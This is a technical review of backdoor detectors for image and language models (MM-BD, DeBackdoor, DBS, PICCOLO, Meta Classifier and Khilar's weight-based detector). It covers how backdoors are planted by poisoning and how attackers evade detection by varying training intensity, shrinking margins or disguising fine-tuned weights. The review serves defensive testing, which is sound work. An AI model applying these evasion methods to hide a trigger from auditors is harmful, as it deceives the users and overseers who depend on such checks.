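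The three steps alone do not support this conclusion, because the third works only for an additive trigger. A patch or a warp changes each image differently, so there is no single v to isolate. The pattern must also be a valid image by itself, so it cannot darken pixels, which would require negative values.

The inequality also compares the target class only with the source class, while MM-BD's margin compares it with every other class. Suppose τ = 2 and there is a third class, "warning". The source image has logits of 7 for the source class, 5 for the target and 0 for "warning". The trigger adds 0, 4 and 7 to these, giving 7, 9 and 7. The image meets the assumption both with and without the trigger. On the trigger alone, the target leads the source by 4, which is 2τ, but "warning" scores 7, so the target's margin is 4 − 7 = −3.

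The gap closes if the attacker uses every other class as a source, because the same steps then give the target a lead of at least 2τ over each of them, and therefore a margin of at least 2τ. But the argument still compares only minimum values: an ordinary class is guaranteed a margin of at least τ, and some unusual input could give it 10τ. The argument makes a large target margin plausible but doesn't prove that it will be the largest, so the case for MM-BD depends on experiments.

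### MM-BD's results

On CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on 30 models for each trigger and each choice of source classes.

| Trigger | Nine source classes | One source class |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| One pixel | 100% | 83.3% |
| Noise patch | 100% | 90.0% |
| One-colour patch | 100% | 76.7% |
| Blended patch | 100% | 86.7% |

MM-BD detected the backdoor in 147 of 150 models with nine source classes and in 127 of 150 with one. The drop is consistent with the gap in the linear argument, although real networks are not linear and other explanations are possible. MM-BD passed 86.7% of clean models, 20 percentage points more than PT-RED and ABS together. It also caught every one-colour patch with nine source classes, which that pair often missed. It took about 27 seconds per model, less than a tenth of the time *Neural Cleanse* took.

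MM-BD's detection rate still depended somewhat on the type of trigger. The faint chessboard was among the easiest triggers for PT-RED and *Neural Cleanse*, but MM-BD detected only 73.3% of chessboard models on road signs and six of ten on CIFAR-100. On road signs, it detected 86.7% of models with the one-colour patches on which *Neural Cleanse* had failed. In a study of how to remove the chessboard backdoor, Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that it changes the activity of many neurons slightly instead of a few neurons strongly. That may also make the margin less unusual.

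Wang, Xiang and colleagues again used CIFAR-10 to test MM-BD against two newer attacks that assume control of training. MM-BD detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten input-aware models. WaNet's noise mode should matter less to a detector that does not work by imitating the trigger. The input-aware result is more surprising, because the explanation for why MM-BD works relies on every poisoned image carrying the same pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the input-aware patterns differ in their pixels but have similar features inside the network.

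The samples are so small that a detector that catches only half of all input-aware models would catch eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. The WaNet and input-aware models also used a different version of ResNet18 from the clean CIFAR-10 models, so the false positive rate for that version is unknown. An attacker who knows about MM-BD can train the model to have a smaller margin.

MM-BD also caught one label-smoothed model at each of the poisoning rates 0.16%, 0.4% and 1%. One model per rate is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the results are interesting because this attack is meant to limit the network's confidence. MM-BD can build an image that combines or exaggerates the attack's several triggers, which might explain why the margin was still unusual. MM-BD's results on clean-label attacks depended much more on the poisoning rate.

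A simple design, the "all-to-all" attack, defeats MM-BD's usual decision rule. Every class is the target for some other class, so every margin reflects a backdoor and none stands out. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten such models and found that their margins were almost completely separate from those of ten clean models. A fixed threshold could therefore detect the attack, but to set it the user would need clean models for the same task, which MM-BD's threat model rules out, or some other knowledge.

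Among models that recognise spoken commands, MM-BD correctly identified all ten backdoored models and all ten clean ones. Among models that classify objects from sets of 3D points, it detected seven of ten backdoored models and correctly classified eight of ten clean ones as clean. Wang, Xiang and colleagues caution that its gradual search may not suit language, because words cannot change in small steps as pixel values can.

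Neither Xu and colleagues' comparison nor the case study in the 2025 review included MM-BD, so these results all come from its designers. Its score of eight out of ten on input-aware models therefore can't be compared directly with BAN's 59 out of 60, especially since only BAN had clean images.

### Searching a list of triggers without seeing the weights

All the detectors so far need the model's weights. DeBackdoor needs only its outputs, so a company could use it on a model whose weights it can't access. Popovic and colleagues give the detector a list of trigger types, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warps. For each type and each possible target class, it searches for a trigger using simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger, repeatedly makes a small random change, and checks whether the new trigger works better. Early in the search it often accepts worse triggers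 to avoid getting stuck, and later it accepts them less often.

The ordinary ASR is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not change any predictions. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version:

average over images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the target class's score minus the highest other score, and λ is set to 0.6. Popovic and colleagues define the scores as probabilities, which would cap δ at 1 and the result at about 0.65, but they report values up to 0.999, so the scores are presumably logits. In that case, a target class that leads by 5 would count as 0.95 of a success, and one that trails by 5 as 0.05.

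On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road signs, DeBackdoor completely separated backdoored from clean models for both WaNet and LIRA, an attack in which the attacker fully controls training and learns a faint noise trigger for each image. For WaNet, the search used the same kind of warping field as the attack, with the grid sizes from the WaNet paper. The test therefore shows that DeBackdoor can find a trigger when its search includes the right type, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar warp.

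LIRA is a better test of how DeBackdoor performs when its search only partly matches the trigger. DeBackdoor searched for a single fixed noise pattern, although LIRA makes a different one for each image, and it found fixed patterns that worked on many images. Popovic and colleagues describe these as by-products of training. An attacker can discourage them by training the network to ignore a pattern made for another image, as the input-aware attack does. The LIRA training objective that Popovic and colleagues give has no term for this. They did not test the input-aware attack, so DeBackdoor's success on LIRA may not carry over to it.

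The detector's usual threshold can also fail even when the scores of backdoored and clean models separate completely. Popovic and colleagues normally flag a model when the smooth success rate exceeds 95%. On CIFAR-10, the triggers found for LIRA models averaged 75.0%, compared with 15.8% for clean models. A threshold of 50% might separate the two groups, but at 95% the detector would miss at least some of the LIRA models. A user with one suspect model couldn't tell from that model alone that the threshold was too high.

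The road-sign tests with a single source class are closer to the stop-sign attack. In these tests, DeBackdoor detected 100% of models with a patch trigger, 76% with a blended trigger and 74% with a filter trigger, with false positive rates of 2%, 0% and 4%. Based on the reported times for a 43-class road-sign model, searching for patches, blended patterns, warps and LIRA's noise would take about 92 minutes on one graphics processor, although users can search several classes at once.

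Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which depends on a list of known threats, and accept that DeBackdoor may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a suitable type. But not every new attack requires a new type. The patch search also caught c-BaN, in which a generator produces many different patches and places them at random positions.

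## Varying how strongly the backdoor is trained

An attacker who runs the training can make a backdoor harder to detect by adjusting ordinary training settings, without changing the trigger or the loss function. These settings include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and the poisoning rate. Of these, a poisoning-only attacker chooses only the poisoning rate.

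Many tests of detectors use a single combination of training settings. Wang and colleagues trained all the CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison for 60 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. They chose enough poisoned images for each trigger to make the attack succeed: 500 for the patches, 1,000 for the one-pixel and blended triggers, and 2,000 for the chessboard. Each detection rate therefore comes from 30 models trained with the same settings, and a high rate is little evidence that the detector would work under other settings.

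The TrojAI organisers varied the settings more. They trained one set of 420 language models with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004, poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and 197 trigger phrases. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ranges reflect what makes a backdoor effective and quick to train. An attacker trains the backdoor only once and needs it to work often enough, so they can leave the usual range if that helps them avoid detection.

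### Weak and strong training in language models

Yan and colleagues put backdoors into models that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and into models that label forum posts as hate speech or not. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor at three levels of "intensity", their term for how thoroughly the model learns from the poisoned data.

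| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. DBS and PICCOLO use trigger inversion, but search among the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The third, Meta Classifier, works like META but compares statistics of the weights, such as the average and maximum in each layer. They trained it on 100 models, half of them with backdoors.

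On a standard benchmark of 140 TrojAI models, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17%, and Meta Classifier flagged none. The next table gives the detection rates on Yan and colleagues' own backdoored models, averaged over the three triggers. All of these models use RoBERTa-Base, a small language model from 2019.

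| Data | Detector | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta Classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta Classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Conservative training lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Aggressive training also lowered it in 12, though not the same 12. In two of the 18, the rate was already zero at moderate intensity, so it could not fall.

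A few results went strongly the other way. PICCOLO detected 5% of film-review models with a word trigger after moderate training and 93% after aggressive training. Testers therefore can't assume that backdoors trained at one extreme are always the hardest to detect.

Results on the TrojAI benchmark poorly predicted detection rates even for the moderately trained models. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models, which also judge sentiment, but only 2% of the moderately trained film-review models. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues stopped moderate training as soon as the attack worked.

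Aggressive training still produced effective attacks, so weak attacks don't explain the detectors' misses. The ASR was 100% for every combination of trigger and dataset except one, where it was 75%, and clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Conservative training made the attack less effective, but many attackers would accept that to make the backdoor harder to detect. With a sentence trigger on the hate-speech data, the ASR fell from 98% to 91%, while DBS's detection rate fell from 90% to 55%.

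The main experiment changes at least two settings at a time, so it doesn't show which one matters. In a smaller clean-label experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 10% throughout. DBS still fell from 70% at moderate intensity to 30% after conservative training and 0% after aggressive training. Changing the learning rate and the length of training can therefore defeat this detector without any change in the poisoned data.

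They also tested a more recent model, Llama 3.2 1B. Meta Classifier detected 77% of the moderately trained models, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones, although the attack success rate was above 90% at every intensity. They did not test larger models, partly because Meta Classifier needs hundreds of trained models.

The study reports no false positive rates for its own two datasets, so some of the lower detection rates may be little higher than the rate of false alarms. DBS, for instance, detected 24% of the aggressively trained film-review models, but it also flagged 17% of clean models on the benchmark.

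### Why both extremes can hide a backdoor

Trigger inversion has to find a trigger and then identify it as one. Yan and colleagues examined how the search's loss changes around the attacker's real trigger. After conservative training, the loss falls smoothly towards the trigger, so the search can reach it. But because this training stopped as soon as the attack worked, the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The detector may therefore find the trigger but classify it as too weak to be a backdoor.

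The average loss of 5.0 is puzzling. In a two-class task, a triggered input that succeeds has a loss of at most 0.69, so an average of 5.0 with an ASR above 70% would require very large losses on the failures. The plotted loss may use a different scale, but the difference in height still fits the explanation.

Aggressive training instead makes the model learn the exact trigger so thoroughly that similar phrases no longer work. The loss is then nearly flat over a wide area around the trigger, so a search that moves step by step towards lower loss has almost no slope to follow. WaNet's noise mode has a similar effect, but aggressive training needs no extra images, only a higher learning rate and more time. On the hate-speech data, however, when the trigger was a single rare word, DBS caught at least 90% of the models at every training intensity. Yan and colleagues think this is because one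 rare word is easy to reconstruct.

Meta Classifier fails on aggressive models for a different reason. It learned from models trained with TrojAI's usual settings, and aggressive models resemble neither the clean nor the backdoored models in that group. It fails even though long training at a high learning rate moves the weights far from those of a clean model, which should make the backdoor easier to detect. Conservative models are much more similar to moderate ones, and Meta Classifier still caught most of the conservative models on RoBERTa-Base.

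Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the detector's training set, and setting the thresholds of inversion detectors using models trained at many intensities. They did not test either remedy. An attacker could also train at an intensity outside the range the defender included.

### A missed backdoor or a failed attack?

Wang and colleagues tested the image detector MM-BD at four poisoning rates, training ten CIFAR-10 models at each rate with a clean-label attack. The second column is based on the assumption that the rates are shares of the target class's 5,000 images.

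| Poisoning rate | Altered images | ASR | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 300 | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the attack itself failed and left hardly any backdoor for MM-BD to find. MM-BD flagged one of the ten models trained at that rate, which is similar to the four it flagged among 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. The nine unflagged models therefore shouldn't be counted as misses, even though they make MM-BD appear to fail at low poisoning rates.

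The four misses at 1.5% are harder to excuse, because a trigger that works two times in three is useful to an attacker who can try again or who needs only one stop sign to be misread. The attack clearly worked at 6%, so the two misses are failures of the detector. The difference between eight and ten detections could still be due to chance, since a detector that catches 90% of such models would catch eight or fewer out of ten about 26% of the time.

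Wang and colleagues give one ASR for each group of ten models. The result would look better for MM-BD if the four missed models at 1.5% had much lower ASRs than the six detected ones. Reporting each model's ASR alongside the detector's decision would show whether they did.

Their claim for MM-BD covers only attacks with a sufficiently high ASR. They illustrate this with a toy problem that has three classes and 500 training points per class. Ten poisoned points gave an ASR of 92%, and 100 gave 99%. The target class's margin stood out in both cases, but more clearly with 100. They suggest that an attacker may prefer the higher poisoning rate because it raises the ASR. Yan and colleagues expect the attacker to accept a lower ASR, and in this example ten times as much poison raised it by only seven percentage points.

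*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), co-written by two of MM-BD's designers, acknowledges that a poisoning rate can be high enough for an effective backdoor but too low for the target class to stand out. The target class's margin comes from both the trigger and the class's ordinary features, while other classes' margins come only from their ordinary features. If the trigger contributes little, another class with very distinctive features can have a margin as large as the target's or larger. The proposed remedy penalises the search for using features found in real images of the class, which shrinks the margins of ordinary classes but keeps the trigger's contribution to the target's. Unlike MM-BD, it requires some clean images of each class.

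### Training that limits memorisation

MM-BD relies on the model learning the trigger too strongly, so a training method that prevents this might hide the backdoor. Differentially private training limits each example's influence by capping its effect on each training step and adding random noise. Wang and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models this way, with a noise patch as the trigger and nine source classes. Every class's margin shrank, but the target class still stood out, and MM-BD detected the backdoor in all five models.

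The average ASR was 87.6%, so the backdoor worked, but clean accuracy was only 58.1%, compared with 91.6% for the same attack with ordinary training. A user who tested the model on a few labelled images would reject it without needing a backdoor detector. The experiment is therefore better evidence for MM-BD's explanation of backdoors than for how well it detects them in models that someone might use. Five models is also a very small sample, since a detector that catches 55% of such models would catch all five about 5% of the time.

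### Strength of the trigger

The attacker can also train the model on a trigger of one strength and later use the same trigger at a different strength. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied both strengths for seven attacks. Models trained on a faint trigger usually also responded to a stronger one, but models trained on a strong trigger often did not respond to a fainter one.

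A tester who measures the ASR only at the training strength can therefore underestimate a backdoor. When Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a white-square trigger at 0.4 opacity, the ASR was 67.7% at that opacity and 96.5% with a fully opaque square. A low ASR may mean that the attack failed or that the tester's trigger was too faint. The same ambiguity could affect MM-BD's clean-label series, which has only one ASR for each rate.

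Most of the defences that Lin and colleagues tested inspect training data or incoming inputs, but two, *Neural Cleanse* and FeatureRE, are post-training detectors, so only the strength used in training can affect their decisions. The table gives average results for the white square. *Neural Cleanse* flags a model that scores above 2, and FeatureRE flags one that scores below −0.75.

| Opacity in training | ASR at the same opacity | *Neural Cleanse* score | FeatureRE value |
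|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.8% | 1.8 | −0.89 |
| 0.4 | 67.7% | 25.1 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 70.1 | −0.80 |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 39.6 | −0.53 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 29.8 | −0.57 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that attackers may escape both detectors by training on a stronger trigger. The evidence supports this for FeatureRE. On average, it flagged the models trained on faint squares and missed those trained on squares with an opacity of 0.6 or more, including those trained on the fully opaque square of an ordinary BadNets attack. This might partly explain why Xu and colleagues found that FeatureRE missed BadNets with its default settings.

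The conclusion is too strong for *Neural Cleanse*. Its score fell from 70.1 to 29.8 as the square became opaque, but 29.8 is still about 15 times the threshold. The scores also varied widely between runs, and in a second set of results the highest came at an opacity of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Lin and colleagues tried to improve the detector by making it search for a trigger that also works when fainter. The modified detector found smaller patterns for every class, so the target class stood out less. At an opacity of 0.6 the score fell from 43.7 to 0.5, and the detector missed a backdoor that the original version had easily detected.

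### Running a sweep

A sweep repeats the same attack at many settings. It can follow these steps:

1. Fix the detector's own settings and threshold, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
2. List the settings that the threat statement lets the attacker choose. For a poisoning-only attacker these are the number of altered examples and the trigger's strength. A training-control attacker also chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs.
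3. Choose values well outside the usual range in both directions. Vary one setting at a time, then try a few combinations of extremes.
4. Train several backdoored models and several clean ones at each combination.
5. Record each model's clean accuracy, its ASR at the training strength, its ASR at the strongest trigger the attacker could use, and the detector's decision.
6. Plot the detection rate against the ASR, labelling each point with its settings.
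7. Set aside the settings at which the attack misses the goal in the threat statement, and report the lowest detection rate among the rest.

The clean models in step 4 matter because unusual training settings change clean models too. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), which describes a way to catch dishonest training servers by comparing the models they return, reports that clean models differ more from one another at high learning rates. If a tester had no clean models trained for 200 epochs, a detector that flags every model trained that long would appear to handle aggressive training perfectly.

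*HalluProbe* (2026), a paper about a detector for models that process both images and text, reports the detection rate and the attack success rate (ASR) across poisoning rates and training lengths. As the poisoning rate rose, the detection rate came close to its maximum before the ASR did. This favours the defender, because an attacker who lowers the poisoning rate enough to escape detection would also lose some of the attack's success. The paper measures detection on poisoned samples, so its detection rates are not comparable with the share of backdoored models that a post-training detector catches.

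The labels in step 6 are necessary because attacks with nearly the same ASR can be very different to detect. Yan and colleagues' results for the sentence trigger on hate speech show this:

| Intensity | ASR | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 91% | 55% | 35% | 95% |
| Moderate | 98% | 90% | 45% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 100% | 33% | 13% | 0% |

If the attacker needs an ASR of 90%, all three training intensities count toward the worst case. The worst-case detection rates are 33% for DBS, 13% for PICCOLO and 0% for Meta Classifier. Meta Classifier would average 65% over the three intensities, even though it detects none of the aggressively trained backdoors.

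A large benchmark can hide the same problem. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on more than 6,000 backdoored models, with 21 kinds of attack and various poisoning rates. The detector caught 99.03% of them and missed about 58. Those misses would matter little if they were spread evenly over the benchmark, but if most of them shared one setting, an attacker could choose that setting.

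However, the lowest detection rate in a sweep is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models at each of 20 settings, and the tester trains ten models per setting. There is about a 77% chance that the detector will catch seven or fewer of the ten models at one or more settings. The tester should therefore train a new group of models at the setting with the lowest rate and report the detection rate for that group.

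## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A sweep covers attackers who change ordinary training settings, perhaps without knowing which detector the user will run. An attacker who knows the detector can train the model to pass it. Many designers test their detectors against this kind of attack. A successful attack proves that someone can evade the detector, but a failed one may mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak, and designers have little incentive to find a strong attack on their own work.

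Four points help a reader judge how strong such a test was:

- Knowledge and control: what did the attacker know about the detector, and could they change the training or only the data?
- Aim: did the attack try to change the number that the detector compares with its threshold?
- Effort: how many kinds of attack did the testers try, at how many strengths, and with how much computing time?
- A working backdoor: after the attacker's changes, did the trigger still work, and was clean accuracy still normal?

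### MM-BD's test of itself

Wang and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge of MM-BD and full control of training. MM-BD flags a model if one class's largest margin stands out from the rest, so in their first attack they continued training a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to shrink the target class's margin. They tried three strengths of this additional training. The margin stood out less as the strength increased, and MM-BD missed the backdoor at the highest strength. The attack success rate and clean accuracy also fell. Wang and colleagues call these drops moderate but show them only in a graph.

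MM-BD compares the classes with one another, so their second attack also raised the margins of all the other classes. The resulting model had a p-value of 0.34, far above the 0.05 threshold below which MM-BD flags a model. In theory, p-values for clean models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to catch this model would also flag about a third of clean models.

The backdoor still worked, with an ASR of 96.04%. Clean accuracy was 88.75%, while clean models reached about 91.4%. The threat statement for the road-sign company allowed a gap of only one percentage point, so this attack would fail that standard. But the company has no clean model for comparison, so it would have little reason to find 88.75% suspicious. Wang and colleagues describe only one model from the second attack, which is enough to show that evasion is possible but not to estimate how often it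 works.

Most adaptive tests check only for missed backdoors, but an attacker may also want false alarms, for instance to make users distrust the detector. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model to have an abnormally large margin for one class. Its accuracy was normal, at 91.42%, but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored, with a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. They point out that an honest developer would not train a model this way, but an insider trying to undermine MM-BD might.

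### Does the cost of evasion protect the user?

Wang and colleagues argue that evading MM-BD is time-consuming. On one graphics card, 60 epochs of ordinary training took 35 minutes. One epoch of the first attack took 62 minutes, though that could be enough to escape detection. One epoch of the second took 642 minutes, for a total of about 11 hours including the ordinary training.

This is a weak deterrent. An attacker pays the cost once, however many people download the model.

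The argument is stronger for models with many classes. The second attack has to work on every class's margin, and with ten classes it took about ten times as long as the first. If each class took the same time on other datasets, one epoch of the second attack would take about 44 hours for the 43 road-sign classes and more than eight days for 200 classes. An attacker with several graphics cards could finish sooner, and the first attack works on only one class's margin.

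Attackers who can run the detector may not need a special attack, because they can train several ordinary backdoored models and release one that passes. For example, MM-BD caught 76.7% of models with a one-colour patch and a single source class. If each model has the same independent chance of being missed, an attacker who trains nine has a 91% chance that at least one will pass. Training nine takes just over five hours and does not reduce ASR or clean accuracy. The attacker may need more runs than this, because the 76.7% excludes any models that MM-BD flagged for the wrong class.

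Wang and colleagues also note that their attacker needs full control of training, but a dishonest uploader already has it.

They also reply that a user can still remove the backdoor. Their removal method, which limits the activity of each neuron, reduced the average ASR of the first attack's models to 2.3%, with clean accuracy at 85.8%. They report no removal results for the second attack. The larger problem is that a user has no reason to repair a model that the detector has just passed.

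The user could repair every model regardless of the detector's result, but this would cost clean models some accuracy too. The repair method also needs clean images and fails on some triggers. With 20 clean images per class, it left the ASR of the nine-source chessboard backdoor at 99.5%. The removal results are therefore evidence for a separate defence and don't show that MM-BD is harder to evade.

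### Evasion without a cost

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a detector for small fine-tuned language models against increasingly well-informed attackers. The detector compares the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, and uses a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which differences are normal. It then names the token most likely to belong to the trigger, without running the suspect model. The backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the trigger phrase appeared.

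| What the attacker aimed at | Models in which the detector named a trigger token | Models that lost the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary backdoor) | 14 of 14 | None |
| Leaving some of the layers that the detector reads unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| The same, while hiding that those layers were unchanged | 10 of 12 | None |
| Keeping the backdoor out of all the layers that the detector reads, and disguising them | 0 of 16 | 4 |
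| Lowering the detector's own score for the trigger | 0 of 8 | None |

The detector flagged none of the 16 models in the fourth attack, but this overstates the attack's success because four of the models no longer had a working backdoor. All four used the same one of the two disguises that Khilar tried. All eight models with the other disguise kept an ASR of 100%, so an attacker would choose that one.

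The last attack is the closest equivalent to Wang and colleagues' test, since it targets the detector's score directly. The ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%, the same as without the evasion. The attacker needed only the public model and a description of the detector. Khilar used one model for each combination of two trigger phrases and four strengths. Eight models are too few to estimate how often the evasion works, but they show that an attacker can evade the detector without losing accuracy.

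The weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In all eight models, a trigger token ranked first in at least one part of the network, but the detector combines scores from several parts, and another token had the highest combined score. A better way of combining the scores might catch these models, but it would need its own adaptive test because the next attacker would know the new rule.

Khilar had already broken three earlier rules for choosing which layers to read. Khilar tested one of them against a disguise at five strengths, with four models at each. The detector found the trigger in all four models at three of the strengths, in three models at another, and in only one at the strongest. The backdoors worked throughout. The rule would have appeared robust if Khilar had tested only the weaker disguises.

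### Attackers who know the defence but cannot touch the training

Other researchers use "adaptive" for a much weaker attacker. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from BAN's designers) describes a defence called CGD. It sorts a suspicious training set with the help of CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and then retrains the classifier. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TR, which adds a small side branch to the network during training. The branch absorbs the backdoor, and the defender then discards the branch.

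Both teams assume that the attacker knows the defence but has no influence after handing over the poisoned data. The attacker in the TR test also knows the network's architecture and has all the clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after each defence.

| Defence | What the attacker aimed at | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGD | Making the trigger less conspicuous to the suspect model (three versions) | 91.1% to 100% | 1.0% to 2.4% |
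| CGD | Confusing CLIP about what the image shows (two versions) | 77.7% and 85.0% | 1.2% and 0.3% |
| TR | Slowing the learning of the backdoor | 99.99% | 0% |
| TR | Keeping the backdoor out of the side branch | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| TR | Making poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These results look much better than MM-BD's, but two of the tests have weaknesses. CGD flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability. The attack on CLIP mixed features of two classes and gave the image the label of a third. Xu, Yang and colleagues explain that CLIP confused the two mixed classes but still gave the third a low probability, so the false label remained easy to spot. The attacks in the first row were better aimed, and some of their poisoned images got past the sorting, but the retrained model still had almost no backdoor.

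The TR test aimed at the right behaviour, but Zhu and colleagues report no comparison model trained on the same data without TR. The attacker designed each trigger using their own model, and the high ASRs before the defence seem to come from that model. The defender then trained a new one. Zhu and colleagues attribute TR's success to the triggers working poorly on a newly trained model. If so, a new model trained without TR might also have had only a weak backdoor. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the drop in ASR was due to TR.

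Even with these gaps filled, neither test would cover a dishonest uploader. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need control of training. Both defences also need the training data, which someone downloading a finished model does not have.

### Attacks adapted to something else

Some papers test a detector against an attack that its inventors called adaptive but designed for use against other defences. In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues used two existing attacks, Adap-Patch and SSDT, which try to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. They write that BAN resisted both attacks while other methods failed. But *Neural Cleanse* flagged 18 of the 20 models attacked with Adap-Patch, and none of the 20 attacked with SSDT.

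*Neural Cleanse* ignores the network's internal features, so disguising them does not necessarily help an attack evade it. Adap-Patch uses several small patches, which the detector's search is suited to finding. SSDT uses a different trigger for each image and works only on certain source classes, which violates two of the detector's assumptions. SSDT would probably have evaded *Neural Cleanse* even without disguising the features.

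The BAN paper's table of results calls the first attack Adap-Patch, but the text describes Adap-Blend, a related attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The detection rate doesn't show which is correct, because *Neural Cleanse* also catches many blended triggers. Neither attack targeted the number BAN bases its decision on, the share of clean images that the model assigns to one class after BAN disturbs its weights. BAN's success is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a backdoor planted by an attacker who has read the BAN paper.

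In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the same family of attacks to improve their earlier detector, TED. TED follows each incoming image through the layers of the network and checks whether it behaves like other images of its predicted class. They found that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch weakened TED, and designed TED-LaST in response. Both detectors inspect individual inputs rather than the whole model.

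The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that carried a trigger with the share of triggered images that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 100%.

| Dataset and attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 92.9% |
| Road signs, Adap-Blend | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Road signs, Adap-Patch | 60.1% | 98.0% |

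Mo and colleagues then combined several data-poisoning tricks into stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST outscored TED on all 12 combinations. Its lowest score was 85.6%, on a combination where TED scored 58.7%. On road signs, the combinations hardly affected TED, which never scored below 95.1%, so TED-LaST had little room to improve on it.

The loss in ASR and clean accuracy also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the most elaborate combination reached an ASR of only 84.1% and clean accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 99.8% and 86.4% for a basic attack. On road signs, it reached an ASR of 100% and lost no clean accuracy. Testing on CIFAR-10 alone would have suggested that this kind of evasion always involves some loss.

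One of the tricks affected two detectors very differently. It reduced TED's score on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 88.2%, but reduced the score of STRIP, an older detector that overlays each input with other images, from 97.3% to 7.9%.

The comparison is good evidence that TED-LaST fixes a known weakness in TED. But Mo and colleagues tested it only against attackers who knew about older defences, and none of these attacks targets TED-LaST's own score. An attacker who knows how TED-LaST weights the layers could try a different attack.

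### What counts as considering an adaptive attacker

Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of defence papers consider an adaptive attacker, but they write in their introduction that such papers almost never do. Both statements could be true if the 58% includes papers with brief discussions and weak tests, while the introduction refers only to thorough tests. Either way, the 58% is not the share of defences that have survived a strong attack.

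The tests described here would all plausibly count towards such a figure, though they differ in almost every respect.

| Defence | Did the attacker know it? | What the attacker controlled | Aimed at the defence's own measure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | Yes | All of the training | Yes | Attack escaped |
| Khilar's detector | Yes | All of the fine-tuning | Yes, in the last attack | Attack escaped |
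| CGD | Yes | Training data | Partly | ASR of 2.4% or less |
| TR | Yes | Training data | Yes, using a substitute model | ASR of 1.9% or less |
| BAN | No | Depends on the attack | No | BAN resisted both attacks |
| TED-LaST | No | Training data | No | F1 score of 85.6% or more |

MM-BD and Khilar's detector had the worst results, but they also faced the most demanding tests. Comparing only the last column would favour defences whose designers had attacked them less. BAN may be no harder to evade than either of them, since nobody in these papers trained a model specifically to pass it.

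### Making an adaptive test convincing

The tester should first identify the number that the detector compares with a threshold, then design the attack to keep that number on the side the detector treats as clean. If the detector has several stages, such as reconstructing a trigger and then comparing classes, the tester should attack each stage separately, because the weakest one determines how easy the detector is to evade.

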